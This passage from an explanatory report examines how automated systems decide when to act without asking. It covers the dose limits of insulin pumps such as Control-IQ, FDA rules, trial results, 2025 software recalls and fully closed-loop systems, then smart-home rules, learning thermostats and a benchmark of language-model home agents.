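People who need more insulin reach the 6-unit cap at lower forecasts. The example wearer, whose correction factor is 50 mg/dL per unit, would reach it only at a forecast of about 610 mg/dL. Someone on 100 units a day, the most this version of the software accepts, has a correction factor of about 17 and would reach it at about 280. The cap therefore protects insulin-sensitive people mainly against gross errors, and in practice the 60 percent rule and the hourly interval limit their doses.

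The pump makes no sound and does not vibrate when it starts an automatic bolus. The wearer can cancel the bolus on the screen but has to be looking at the screen to know it has started. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this is close to level eight, at which the computer reports what it did only on request.

### A falling trace and a rising trace

The earlier 3:00 a.m. case fits the Sleep column. The table projects the same wearer's glucose in a straight line. Control-IQ's own forecasts would differ a little because they also account for active insulin.

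| Time | Reading | Change per minute | Forecast | Basal insulin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:15 a.m. | 145 | −1 | 115 | Preset, 0.7 units an hour |
| 2:20 | 140 | −1 | 110 | Slightly reduced |
| 2:40 | 120 | −1 | 90 | Reduced further |
| 3:00 | 100 | −1 | 70 | Stopped |
| 3:15 | 88 | −0.4 | 76 | Restarted at a reduced rate |

The pump starts to reduce basal insulin 40 minutes before stopping it, while glucose is still well within the normal range. Starting early matters because stopping basal insulin has a small, slow effect. A half-hour stop withholds 0.35 units, which leaves glucose about 18 mg/dL higher over several hours than it would have been. The user guide warns that Control-IQ does not treat low glucose and that the wearer has to. Stopping basal insulin also does not stop boluses, so a meal bolus that the wearer has spread over several hours continues while the basal rate is zero.

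In the rising-glucose case, the wearer is awake and eats lunch without announcing it to the pump. Suppose the maximum basal rate is twice the preset rate and little insulin from earlier doses is still active.

| Time | Reading | Change per minute | Forecast | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:00 p.m. | 130 | +0.8 | 154 | Preset rate |
| 1:05 | 135 | +1 | 165 | Basal raised |
| 1:10 | 142 | +1.5 | 187 | Automatic bolus of 0.9 units |
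| 1:40 | 200 | +2 | 260 | Basal at its ceiling, no bolus allowed |
| 2:10 | 240 | 0 | 240 | Second automatic bolus of 0.7 units |

At 1:10 the full correction would be (187 − 110) / 50, or about 1.5 units, and the pump gives 60 percent of it. By 1:40 the forecast is much higher, but the pump can't give another bolus until an hour after the first. At 2:10 the full correction is 2.6 units, but about 1.4 units are still active from the first bolus and the extra basal flow, so the pump gives 60 percent of the remaining 1.2.

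Just before the second bolus, the pump has delivered about 1.7 units beyond the preset flow. If lunch called for 4 units, it has covered less than half of that in the first hour. The restraint keeps a mistaken forecast from causing severe low blood sugar, but also prevents Control-IQ from quickly making up for a missed meal bolus.

### Why withholding insulin came first

Manufacturers automated the safer changes first. The 2009 pump stopped insulin when glucose reached a preset low. Medtronic's MiniMed 640G, released in 2015, stopped it when an algorithm forecast a low. The MiniMed 670G, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in September 2016, could also raise the basal rate, but aimed for a cautious 120 mg/dL. Control-IQ, with its hourly boluses, followed in December 2019. Medtronic's later 780G also gives automatic boluses and aims for 100 mg/dL by default.

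The order made sense given the example wearer's numbers. If a false forecast stops basal insulin for an hour, the pump withholds 0.7 units and glucose ends up about 35 mg/dL higher, which is rarely dangerous. If a faulty sensor instead leads to a forecast of 250 when glucose is steady at 120, Control-IQ would give a 1.7-unit bolus, enough to lower glucose by 84, to a life-threatening 36. If the sensor recovered, the pump could stop basal insulin, but it would take 2.4 hours at zero to withhold as much insulin as the bolus added.

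Even so, a pump that cannot give automatic boluses can still add a lot of insulin by raising the basal rate. In a July 2026 comparison of systems by ADCES (2026), the US association of diabetes educators, one pump may give an automatic bolus every five minutes whenever glucose is above 120. Another never gives one but can raise the basal rate to four times its usual level. For the example wearer, an hour at that rate would add 2.1 units, more than twice Control-IQ's first bolus in the lunch example. A raised rate differs from a bolus in that the pump can cut it at the next reading, after adding less than 0.2 units.

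Control-IQ's Sleep mode follows the same reasoning. It targets a narrower glucose range than during the day, because fewer things disturb glucose at night, but it changes only basal insulin. Under the decision formula, a sleeping person's inability to answer is a reason for the system to act without asking, but Tandem's design allows this only for changes the pump can stop within five minutes.

Some evidence suggests the early restrictions were tighter than necessary. In the FLAIR trial, 113 teenagers and young adults used the 670G and the newer Medtronic system for three months each, in random order. They spent 67 percent of the time in range with the newer system and 63 percent with the 670G, and 2.1 percent below range with each. The newer system had both a lower glucose target and automatic boluses. The trial didn't test these changes separately, but together they did not increase time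 below range.

Systems that stop insulin are still sold as a simpler option. Templer reports that pumps that stop insulin when they forecast low glucose reduce lows without increasing highs, but Boughton and Hovorka conclude that fewer lows sometimes come with more time at high glucose.

### US rules for interoperable controllers

Before Control-IQ, the FDA approved automatic dosing software only as part of a fixed combination of pump, sensor and algorithm. It regulated those combinations as class III devices, its highest-risk category, according to Healio's *FDA authorizes marketing of first interoperable insulin dosing controller* (2019). On December 13, 2019, the agency put Control-IQ in a new category, interoperable automated glycemic controllers, for software that calculates doses and can command any compatible manufacturer's pump.

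This category is in class II, for moderate-risk devices. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets out the rules in full (21 CFR 862.1356). A manufacturer has to provide clinical data that represent the people who will use the controller, and a study showing that those users can operate it safely. The FDA can also require data collection after the product goes on sale, to catch rare harms.

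Other requirements cover how the devices connect. A controller may take glucose readings only from sensors that meet the FDA's standard for integrated monitors and send commands only to pumps that meet a matching standard, unless the agency accepts an alternative. Treatment must stay safe when communication drops out. The controller must keep a log of its commands, the pump's confirmations, malfunctions, alerts and lost connections, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. Because the parts may come from different companies, the manufacturer needs a plan for who investigates a complaint.

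The regulation sets no maximum dose, minimum glucose target or limit on how often a controller may give a bolus. Manufacturers propose these limits and the FDA reviews the evidence. This lets designers improve an algorithm without waiting for a new regulation, but it also explains why one approved pump may give a bolus every five minutes and another may give none. The FDA does distinguish controllers that can only stop and restart insulin, which have a separate code in its *Product Classification* database. In February 2026 it cleared one from Medtronic under the same regulation, in a letter that Innolitics (2026) reproduces.

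Class II status also makes later changes easier, because a manufacturer can get clearance by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Tandem has used this route to extend its updated algorithm, Control-IQ+, to adults with type 2 diabetes in February 2025 (FDA, 2025) and to pregnant women with type 1 diabetes on April 24, 2026 (FDA, 2026).

The pregnancy clearance for Control-IQ+ needed no new software testing, but relied on CIRCUIT, a randomised trial of 91 women. The trial's main measure was the share of time with glucose between 63 and 140 mg/dL. Control-IQ+ still uses its usual ranges, so in Normal mode it raises basal insulin only when forecast glucose reaches 160 mg/dL, which is above the pregnancy range. In Sleep mode it does so at 120 mg/dL.

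The 2022 version of Control-IQ capped the preset basal rate at 3 units an hour, and Control-IQ+ allows 15. The highest daily total the software accepts has doubled from 100 to 200 units, according to Close Concerns' *Tandem announces US launch of Control-IQ+*. People with type 2 diabetes often need such doses because their bodies respond weakly to insulin. Tandem Diabetes Care's *Correction Factor* page, which covers the newer software, gives the same figures for automatic boluses as before: 180, 110 and 60 percent.

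### Results in trials

The main type 1 diabetes trial of Control-IQ randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 and over to the system or to a pump and CGM without closed-loop control. Over six months, time in range rose from 61 to 71 percent with Control-IQ, a gain of about 2.4 hours a day, and stayed at 59 percent in the control group. Time below range was 1.6 percent with Control-IQ and 2.3 percent without, a difference of ten minutes a day. Everyone finished the trial. In a 16-week trial of 101 children aged 6 to 13, time in range was 67 percent with Control-IQ and 55 percent in the control group, with no clear difference in lows.

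Other systems have produced gains of similar size. Boughton and Hovorka cite a 2018 meta-analysis of 40 studies in which early closed-loop systems added 9.6 percentage points to time in range and cut time below range by about 20 minutes a day. *Therapy Settings Associated with Optimal Outcomes for t:slim X2 with Control-IQ Technology* (Messer and Breton, 2023) reports an average gain of 9 to 12 points across later meta-analyses, without more hypoglycemia.

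Messer and Breton also analysed records from everyday use and found that stronger correction factors were associated with more time in range and only negligibly more hypoglycemia. A stronger factor makes each automatic bolus bigger. If the example wearer's factor fell from 50 to 44, the bolus at 1:10 p.m. would rise from 0.9 to about 1 unit. Tandem now suggests factors this strong for people who struggle with mealtime doses. The records are observational, though, so the association may arise because clinicians chose stronger settings for patients who were already less prone to lows. Even with automation, whoever enters the settings makes part of the dosing decision.

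A more recent type 1 trial is weaker evidence because it had no control group. It tested Control-IQ+ with Lyumjev, a faster-acting insulin, in 179 people for 13 weeks. Rates of severe hypoglycemia and ketoacidosis were lower than in a US clinic registry, according to FDA (2025), but all the participants were experienced Control-IQ users, who probably had a lower risk of both than the average registry patient.

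In type 2 diabetes, the largest randomised trial is Tandem's own, called 2IQP and published in March 2025. It assigned 319 people at 21 centers in the United States and Canada to Control-IQ+ or to their usual insulin treatment with a CGM. Lau and Senior (2025), in *In insulin-treated T2D, automated insulin delivery reduced HbA1c without increasing hypoglycemic events*, summarise the results after 13 weeks:

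| Measure | Control-IQ+ | Usual treatment with a CGM |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range at the start | 48% | 51% |
| Time in range at the end | 64% | 52% |
| Fall in HbA1c (percentage points) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Weight gain | 2.4 kg | 0.9 kg |

HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months. A 16-point gain in time in range means nearly four more hours a day in the target glucose range. Participants kept the automatic mode on 93 percent of the time, and a third of them were 65 or older. People who took fixed mealtime doses benefited about as much as those who matched doses to carbohydrate, which suggests that automatic corrections can make up for some imprecision at meals.

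The Control-IQ+ group had one episode of severe low blood sugar and no ketoacidosis, according to Innolitics' *K243823* (2025), a summary of the FDA file. The group also had more non-serious episodes of high blood sugar than the comparison group, mostly from problems with the pump's tubing or needle, which people who inject insulin don't face.

Before the trial, 96 percent of the participants were injecting insulin. The trial therefore compared a pump with an algorithm against treatment that was mostly by injection, and it cannot show how much of the benefit came from automatic dosing. The type 1 trials provide better evidence on this because their control groups also wore pumps. This trial also lasted only thirteen weeks, which is too short to reveal rare harms or show whether people keep up the routine.

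A later meta-analysis combined 2IQP with two other randomised trials and six observational studies, covering 1,530 people. According to Close Concerns' *Meta-analysis of AID use in T2D shows significant glycemic benefits*, time in range rose by an average of 16 percentage points, and body weight did not increase. Most of these studies were not randomised, so 2IQP provides better evidence on weight.

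### Two software defects in 2025

The clinical trials were too small to test for rare software failures, and Tandem recalled Control-IQ+ software twice in 2025. The earlier recall involved a defect in version 7.9. If the pump lost contact with the sensor for a while and glucose was above 255 at the start or end of the gap, the software miscalculated the trend across it and could give too much or too little insulin.

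The recall began in February and covered only 63 pumps, but FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) put it in the agency's most serious class, for defects with a reasonable chance of causing serious injury or death. Tandem phoned the users and told them to turn off Control-IQ+ immediately and let the pump run on its preset rates.

The other defect could make a pump give an unexpected automatic correction bolus, "which could result in hypoglycemia," according to the FDA notice reproduced in AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026* (2025). It appeared when certain versions of the software on Tandem's t:slim X2 and Mobi pumps ran with the Dexcom G7 sensor. Tandem began the recall on August 5, and the FDA published it on October 29 as class II, meaning that any harm would probably be temporary or that serious harm was unlikely. RegDataLab's *Z-0232-2026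 Class II Ongoing* (2025) lists 122,958 affected products.

Both faults arose where the pump's software handles data from a separate sensor, a point where connecting devices adds risk. The FDA requires manufacturers to test those connections, and Tandem had to meet that requirement before it could sell the software. Unlike a doctor's error in calculating one patient's dose, a defect in shared software can affect everyone who runs that version.

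The notice does not state the size or cause of the unexpected boluses. A cap such as the 6-unit limit would help if the fault lay in the glucose data or the forecast, because the software would still check the dose before delivery, but not if the fault lay in the check itself. The user guide warns that automatic boluses start without sound or vibration, so a wearer may not know to cancel one or eat something before glucose falls.

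## Insulin pumps that no longer ask about meals

Hybrid closed loop systems depend on wearers to announce meals, but many do so late, misjudge the carbohydrate or forget. In several recent trials, researchers dropped the announcements, so the algorithm had to detect meals from glucose sensor readings. The results show how much worse a system performs without information that only the wearer has in advance.

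### Why a late start is hard to make up

A meal announcement gives the pump notice that glucose is about to rise, and roughly how far, before the sensor shows any change. Insulin acts slowly, so a 4-unit bolus taken at 12:45 for a 1:00 lunch has its strongest effect between 1:25 and 1:45, while the food is raising glucose.

Without the announcement, the algorithm has to infer lunch from the sensor's slightly delayed readings, and it takes several rising readings to do so with reasonable confidence. If it gives the same 4 units of insulin at 1:20, their effect peaks between 2:00 and 2:20, after much of the rise in blood sugar.

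Extra insulin can't fully correct the delay. Insulin given at 2:00 to bring down a peak is still lowering glucose at 6:00, after lunch has been absorbed. A cautious algorithm therefore leaves glucose high for a few hours, and an aggressive one risks a low in the late afternoon. High-carbohydrate meals make both problems worse. At a diabetes technology conference in 2026, Gregory Forlenza of the University of Colorado said that current insulins are still too slow to eliminate dosing before meals, according to Close Concerns' *Insulet initiates EVOLVE pivotal trial for fully closed-loop AID in T2D*.

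Faster insulins reduce the delay, while some other drugs slow digestion. GLP-1 receptor agonists, which many people take for type 2 diabetes or weight loss, flatten the rise in glucose after a meal but often upset the stomach. Some experimental systems can also give glucagon to stop glucose from falling too low, which lets them dose insulin more aggressively.

### Meal detection and small repeated boluses

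People with diabetes and their families wrote the first automated insulin systems for home use, years before any company sold one, and published the code. One of their algorithms, OpenAPS, now runs in phone apps such as AndroidAPS. Its early versions required users to enter carbohydrates, as commercial systems do. Users wanted more help with high glucose after meals, so the developers added two features, which *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) describes.

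Unannounced meal detection lets the algorithm respond quickly to an unexpected rise in glucose without a carbohydrate entry. The algorithm can infer a meal by comparing the actual change in glucose with the change that active insulin should produce. If active insulin should be lowering glucose by 0.5 mg/dL a minute but glucose is rising by 1.5, something is adding 2 mg/dL a minute, and food is the most likely cause.

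Supermicroboluses are small automatic boluses that the algorithm pairs with a cut in basal insulin, so that insulin starts working sooner. For the wearer in the earlier examples, whose preset basal rate is 0.7 units an hour, the pump might give 0.35 units at once and stop the basal flow for half an hour. If the glucose rise was a sensor error, the wearer has still received the usual amount of insulin for that half hour, but all of it at the start.

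If glucose keeps rising, the pump can repeat the bolus at the next reading. Twelve boluses would deliver 4.2 units in an hour, 3.5 more than the preset flow. Control-IQ added about 1.7 in the earlier lunch example. But mistakes become more harmful as the boluses add up. Four contain two hours' worth of basal insulin, so the algorithm needs firm limits on how it responds to sensor noise and to rises that food didn't cause.

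*Full closed loop open‐source algorithm performance comparison in pigs with diabetes* tested two open-source systems with different algorithms, neither of which received meal announcements. AndroidAPS kept the pigs' glucose in range 58 percent of the time, and Loop 35 percent. At lunch, the pigs had low glucose 1.4 percent of the time on AndroidAPS and 10 percent on Loop. Quick dosing did not necessarily cause more lows, but even AndroidAPS left the pigs out of range about two-fifths of the time.

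### Trials with and without announcements

*Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement* (Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026) reports CLOSE-IT, the longest randomised test in people. Adults with type 1 diabetes used AndroidAPS with meal announcements for 12 weeks. For the next 12 weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 36 of them to stop announcing meals and 37 to continue, then compared the two groups' time in range over the last 14 days.

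| Group | Time in range after the run-in | Time in range at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped announcing meals | 69% | 66% |
| Continued announcing meals | 70% | 69% |

After adjusting for the run-in, announcing meals was better by 2.2 percentage points, or about half an hour a day. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 6.2 points worse without announcements to 1.7 points better, so the true loss could be an hour and a half a day or nothing at all. A treatment is non-inferior if researchers can rule out a loss larger than a margin they chose beforehand, and Lal and colleagues report that the preliminary analysis met that test (p = 0.009).

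Eating less carbohydrate can make any algorithm look good, but the two groups in CLOSE-IT ate similar amounts, and the trial excluded anyone on a low-carbohydrate diet. The wearers had used the system for 12 weeks before they stopped announcing meals, which probably helped them, so a beginner might do worse.

In Pancreas4ALL, a smaller trial at a residential camp, 16 adolescents spent three days in each of three modes, in random order. They entered a carbohydrate count in one mode, told the system about a meal without counting in another, and did not tell it about meals in the third. Average time in range was between 79.9 and 83.3 percent in all three. Time below 54 mg/dL was 1.05 percent with carbohydrate counts and zero in the other two modes. Nine days with 16 teenagers can show that the approach is feasible, but cannot detect a difference as small as the one in CLOSE-IT.

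Results with a commercial algorithm were less favourable. MiniMed, the diabetes business that Medtronic spun off in 2026, tested its Vivera algorithm on 24 adults in three consecutive three-week phases. Time in range averaged 82.3 percent when participants announced every meal, 73.8 percent when they announced none, and 76.7 percent when they could choose, according to Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*. Going without announcements lowered time in range by 8.5 points, or about two hours a day, and letting participants choose recovered only about a third of that.

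The loss was four times as large as in CLOSE-IT, most likely because of who took part. The Vivera participants were already at about 83 percent on Medtronic's 780G pump, and people who announce meals that carefully have more to lose when they stop. Time below 54 mg/dL stayed between 0.2 and 0.3 percent in every phase, so almost all of the loss came from high glucose. Everyone went through the phases in the same order, so other explanations are possible. Medtronic (2026) reports 76.3 percent for 780G users on days when they missed a mealtime bolus, though the pump's instructions still require meal announcements.

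Tandem's experimental Freedom system was tested on harder meals. Ten adults spent 72 hours in a hotel, exercised every day and took no mealtime insulin. The median dinner had 96 grams of carbohydrate and 53 grams of fat, and fat slows digestion and can keep glucose rising for hours. Median time in range was 61 percent, compared with 56 percent during the previous week at home on Control-IQ with mealtime boluses, a difference that chance could explain. Overnight it was 96 percent, compared with 70 percent at home, so most of the time out of range must have been during the day, when people were eating. Because the trial had no control group and the diet differed from the week before, it is better evidence of safety (0.4 percent of the time below 70 mg/dL) than of benefit.

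### What it was like to stop counting

The University of Cambridge group that developed CamAPS FX also built a version that needs no carbohydrate entries or mealtime boluses, and tested it in the CLEAR trial. The 26 participants all had an HbA1c of at least 8 percent, well above the usual goal. They used the new system for eight weeks and their ordinary pump with a glucose sensor for another eight, in random order. Glucose levels improved on the new system, and lows did not increase.

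Lakshman, Hartnell and colleagues (2024), in *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults*, interviewed 11 of them afterwards. Several had worried about giving up control. One man said that after years of diabetes "you think you're the only person who can control it." Another carried his old pump as a backup for the first couple of weeks and never needed it. Most took between a few days and two weeks to adjust, and by the end all 11 trusted the system.

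Participants described relief at no longer calculating doses, especially when eating out, and most slept better. All were happy with their overnight glucose. Opinions on glucose after meals varied, and one participant said his was high more often than not because the insulin worked too slowly. Another, who had previously kept his glucose high to avoid lows, had many more lows than before.

Some people snacked more, and some found it hard to go back to counting carbohydrates when the trial ended. A person who uses such a system for years would presumably find it even harder, which matters if the pump fails and they have to dose by hand.

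These are the views of 11 volunteers, eight of them men, who were comparing the system with a pump that did not adjust itself. Someone who already has a hybrid closed loop would gain less. The participants also kept some control over the dose. They could change the glucose target, or press "Boost" or "Ease Off" to temporarily raise or lower insulin delivery.

### Products and a definition

CamDiab, the Cambridge company that sells CamAPS FX, received European approval in January 2026 for an algorithm that works without meal announcements. *World’s first, commercially available, fully closed-loop algorithm*, from the nurses' group DISN UK, reproduces the approval announcement, which described a pilot for early 2026 and a wider release to follow. CamDiab and its partner mylife Diabetes Care have since launched the algorithm as CamAPS Liberty, a mode wearers can turn on in the existing app,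 according to Close Concerns' *mylife and CamDiab introduce CamAPS Liberty fully closed-loop feature*. Availability depends on local approvals.

CamAPS Liberty uses a more proactive version of the algorithm, which anticipates changes in glucose and adjusts insulin within set safety limits. Roman Hovorka, the Cambridge professor who directs CamDiab, has suggested it for people who want to step back temporarily from intensive self-management and for people whose glucose is poorly controlled. In trials, it did better than ordinary pump treatment but did not reach the usual goal of keeping glucose in range 70 percent of the time. Close Concerns asked what would return a wearer to manual mode and what the system does if something fails.

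In the United States, comparable systems are still in trials. Insulet, which makes the tubeless Omnipod pump, has begun EVOLVE, a randomised trial of up to 350 adults with type 2 diabetes who use insulin, at up to 40 American sites. The company plans to apply to the FDA in 2027 and start selling the system in 2028. The system needs no starting settings because it works out the dose during use. In an earlier study of 24 people, time in range averaged 68 percent without boluses, with no severe lows, according to MedTech Dive, a trade news site. Starting with type 2 diabetes makes sense for safety because many people with it still produce some insulin.

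MedTech Dive reports that MiniMed is testing Vivera in type 1 diabetes and by mid-2026 had enrolled about half the participants needed for the trial that will support its application. Wearers will still be able to take a bolus. Tandem planned to start its own pivotal trial in 2026 and file with the FDA in 2027.

Some companies and researchers have used "fully closed loop" to mean only that the wearer doesn't announce meals, while others mean that the wearer enters nothing at all. In October 2026, Brynn Marks of the charity Breakthrough T1D and colleagues published a roadmap that sets a standard for type 1 diabetes. According to Isaacs's summary in *Diabetes Dialogue* (2026), a fully closed loop must work without mandatory announcements of meals or physical activity.

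The roadmap ranks systems by time in tight range, the share of time glucose stays between 70 and 140 mg/dL. Class 3 systems must exceed 50 percent, Class 2 systems 70 percent and Class 1 systems 90 percent, all with less than 1 percent of time under 54 mg/dL. Class 1a adds a 30-minute exercise test during which glucose may never fall below 54 mg/dL. Trials must also show that the system meaningfully reduces distress and improves quality of life among people who start with poor scores, without making others worse. This requirement guards against enrolling only highly engaged people who eat little carbohydrate.

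The lowest class corresponds to roughly 70 percent of time in the ordinary range. Vivera's 73.8 percent without announcements would probably meet that threshold, but the 66 percent in CLOSE-IT probably would not.

### What the wearer still has to manage

Lal and colleagues set out the path to full automation as a ladder, described from the wearer's side. Each step removes a task.

| Step | What the system takes on | What the wearer still manages |
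|---|---|---|
| Pump with a glucose sensor | Showing glucose continuously | Lows, highs, meals, exercise, changes in insulin needs, equipment failure |
| Pump that suspends insulin | Withholding insulin for lows | Highs, meals, exercise, changes in insulin needs, equipment failure |
| Hybrid closed loop | Adding some insulin for highs | Meals, exercise, changes in insulin needs, equipment failure |
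| No meal announcements | Covering meals | Exercise, changes in insulin needs, equipment failure |
| No announcements of any kind | Coping with exercise, stress and illness | Equipment failure |
| Fully closed loop | Running for days without attention | Occasional equipment failure |

AndroidAPS in CLOSE-IT was on the fourth step. Its users still had to report sudden changes in their insulin needs, for example by setting a temporary glucose target before a run. Lal and colleagues point out that people easily forget to do this, particularly because such changes happen less often than meals. The requirement may also put some people off exercise, since exercise is now one of the few activities that require them to use the system.

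Equipment failure is harder to recognise without meal reports. If a pump's tube blocks, glucose rises, and an algorithm designed for unannounced meals may order more insulin, which never reaches the body. On a hybrid system, a steep rise with no recorded meal is at least a clue to the fault. To help wearers catch ketoacidosis early, MiniMed and the sensor maker Abbott are working on a sensor that measures ketones as well as glucose. Lal and colleagues caution that nobody has yet validated continuous ketone monitoring for routine prevention.

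They also propose that people should be able to move down the ladder as well as up, as their needs, preferences or circumstances change. Some OpenAPS users count carbohydrate at one meal and report nothing at the next. Others enter a rough estimate, or take a small bolus as they start eating and leave the rest to the algorithm. In one trial, 32 adults entered every meal as 50 grams of carbohydrate and took a fixed dose based on their usual meal size. Their glucose was in range 79 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent on conventional treatment without automation.

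OpenAPS doesn't adapt to a person's habit of announcing meals, so the wearer can switch freely between announcing them and not. A system that does learn such habits may dose badly for a while after the wearer changes them. OpenAPS is difficult to set up, however, because it has more adjustable settings than any other automated insulin delivery system and few clinicians know how to tune them.

### Adapting the person as well as the pump

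Boris Kovatchev, who directs the University of Virginia's Center for Diabetes Technology, argues for "co-regulation," in which the algorithm learns from the person's data while the person learns what the algorithm will do. In the center's *CDT Researchers Find the Future of Diabetes Management Isn’t Automation* (2026), he disagrees that the best way forward is simply to take tasks away from the wearer. Time in range usually improves when people start automated delivery, then levels off at 70 to 75 percent, which his group attributes to users not adapting well to how the system behaves.

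The group tested this in a six-month trial with 72 people who had type 1 diabetes and already used AID. *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, a separate paper on testing simulated patients, describes the trial as randomised. Software matched each person to a "digital twin," a computer model of how their glucose responds to insulin. Every two weeks, the software used the twin to improve the insulin system's settings. Participants could also replay their own data with different settings, such as a higher overnight basal rate, and see the likely result before changing anything on the pump.

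In the University of Virginia's *Interactive Artificial Pancreas Better Controls Type 1 Diabetes Using Digital Twins* (2025), time in range rose from 72 to 77 percent, a gain of 72 minutes a day, and HbA1c fell from 6.8 to 6.6 percent. These are before-and-after figures, so some of the improvement may come from the extra attention that people pay to their diabetes during any trial. The trial also combined the software's new settings with the participants' experiments, so we can't tell from the overall gain how much of it depended on people learning anything.

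A twin can also mislead its user. It may forecast glucose accurately from someone's records but be wrong about the effect of a different dose. People take more insulin when they eat more, so the records show large doses alongside rising glucose. *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* therefore argues for checking that a twin responds to insulin and carbohydrate in physiologically plausible ways before anyone relies on it.

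The Virginia trial improved automated delivery for people who stayed involved, while CLOSE-IT measured how much glucose control people lost when they were asked to do less. Neither trial compared the two approaches directly, and the same person might want each at different times. Kovatchev's center has also developed a fully automated system, AIDANET, which performed about as well as hybrid systems and helped most when people started with a high HbA1c, according to Close Concerns. A digital twin may help someone who enjoys experimenting with settings and whose glucose is in range 72 percent of the time, but someone with an HbA1c of 9 percent who rarely announces meals has more to gain from a fully automated pump.

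## Automation in the home

An insulin pump that receives no meal announcements has to infer when someone has eaten from glucose readings. Home systems similarly have to infer what people want from motion sensors, clocks and past settings. They decide when to act mainly by following rules an occupant has written, repeating habits learned from the occupants' behaviour, or using a language model to interpret sensor readings and spoken requests.

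### Rules that occupants write

A trigger-action rule pairs a condition with a response, such as "if there is motion after 11 p.m., turn on the hall light." The occupant gives permission once, when writing the rule, and the system then acts whenever the condition is met, without estimating whether anyone needs the light.

Even this rule can go wrong in several ways. If the software reads "after 11 p.m." as a clock time between 23:00 and midnight, the hall stays dark for someone who gets up at 3:00 a.m. A cat can set off the sensor, and the rule never turns the light off again. If a guest is sleeping on a camp bed in the hall, the light will wake them even though the rule is working as written. A careful writer could find the other faults by testing, but would have no reason to think of the guest.

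Most of what people want from a smart home takes one trigger and one action. *Language and Temporal Aspects* (2023) reports that Blase Ur and colleagues analysed 1,590 smart home programs and found that 77.9 percent needed only one of each, while 16.9 percent needed several triggers.

Combined triggers are harder to get right. Huang and Cakmak (2015) argued in *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming* that earlier systems neglected the difference between types of trigger. An event, such as a door opening, happens at one moment, while a state, such as darkness, lasts. Given the rule "if I am home and it is dark, turn on the lamp," some people would expect the lamp to come on at dusk, and others when they arrive home at night. If the system enforces the rule continuously, the lamp will come back on every time someone switches it off.

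Zancanaro et al. (2022) tested ways to prevent such misunderstandings. After reading an explicit description of how the system evaluates rules, people were better at spotting rules that would not do what the user wanted. A second, observational study suggested that writing WHEN for events and WHILE for states also helps. The lamp rule would become "WHEN I arrive home, WHILE it is dark, turn on the lamp," which has only one reading.

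People also struggle to repair rules that fail. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) describe their study, *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, as the first empirical study of how users do this. *Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems* (2024) examined 190 discussion threads about Home Assistant, a popular open-source platform, and concluded that users lacked the necessary knowledge and good tools. People usually post on a forum because something has gone wrong, so the threads show which kinds of problems occur but not how common they are.

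Language models can now write the rules from ordinary speech. These rules may have missing or wrong settings, so the system in *Bridging the gap between natural user expression with complex automation programming* (2024) shows each rule in plain language for the user to correct. That helps only if the user notices the mistake, and the earlier studies found that people often misread rules.

Asking a specific question is another remedy. *Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House* (2026) tested a system that turns everyday language into home reminders. The first version correctly set up triggers based on a device's state in only 2 of 12 cases. An improved version also asked questions, such as whether a reminder should come when the microwave finishes or at a set time, and got 6 of 7 right with new participants. The numbers are small and the questions were not the only change, but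 the questions steered people toward triggers the system could handle.

### Habits that a thermostat learns

A learning thermostat sets its own schedule. The Nest, which went on sale in the United States in October 2011 for $249, was the first for the mass market. It recorded the temperature changes people made, built a schedule from them after about a week, and kept adjusting it as people made more changes. If its motion sensor detected nobody for about two hours, it treated the house as empty and switched to an energy-saving temperature.

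Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 households that had bought a Nest thermostat, and ten of the households also kept diaries for three weeks. Most participants were satisfied overall, mainly because the Nest was easier to use than their old thermostat and they could control it by phone. But they found its learning less useful than they had expected, and they often could not tell what it was trying to learn.

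One man said in February 2012 that his Nest thermostat understood what temperature he liked. By August he was thinking of removing it. His pregnant daughter had come to stay and disliked the heat, so the family turned the temperature down. The thermostat, which had a record of the change but not the reason for it, began to treat the cooler setting as a daily habit.

A thermostat that waited for three weeks of data before changing its schedule would ignore most visits, but it would also take three weeks to adapt to an occupant's new working hours. Yang and Newman propose "exception flagging," which would let people mark a change as temporary. Under the decision formula, the moment after someone turns the dial is a good time to ask whether the change is temporary. That person is awake, nearby and already thinking about the temperature, so the question would take almost none of their attention,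 and only they know the answer.

The participants were mostly affluent and interested in technology, and 18 of the 19 people in charge of the thermostats were men. Less confident users might have had more trouble with the learning, or might never have touched the settings.

Newer systems keep more of the context. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes IoTGPT, an agent that stores separate preferences for situations such as sleeping and exercising. It records them as properties of the room instead of device settings, so if it learns from an air conditioner that the user prefers a cool room, it can apply that preference to a fan. But IoTGPT's only information about the situation comes from the user, so it would have repeated the Nest's mistake unless someone had mentioned the daughter's visit.

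### Agents that interpret requests

A language-model agent starts with a request such as "the room is too dark." It looks up which devices are in the room and their current state, then decides whether the request has one sensible meaning. If it does, the agent sends commands to the devices. Otherwise, it asks the user to clarify. It may also create a rule that runs later without the language model.

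*SMH-Bench* (2026), from a team led by researchers at the appliance maker Midea, tested 13 models on 1,100 such tasks in simulated homes. The smallest homes averaged 5.5 devices and the largest had 135. In one version, the model received a full description of the home and had to answer at once. In the other, it started with a list of rooms and devices and used tools to find out the rest.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 85 percent of tasks with tools. On ambiguous requests, it succeeded 92 percent of the time with tools and 73 percent without. Tools helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 even more on these requests, raising its success rate from 61 to 91 percent. Gemini's weakest category was writing rules for later, where it succeeded 64 percent of the time with tools and 71 percent without. Another model failed when a user wanted the stair and corridor lights to come on at half brightness whenever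 someone was there. The agent understood the request and inspected the sensors, but then asked about the ones it could not find and never created the rule.

The researchers also counted how often four models chose wrongly between acting and asking when they had to answer at once.

| Model | Asked when it should have acted | Acted when it should have asked |
|---|---|---|
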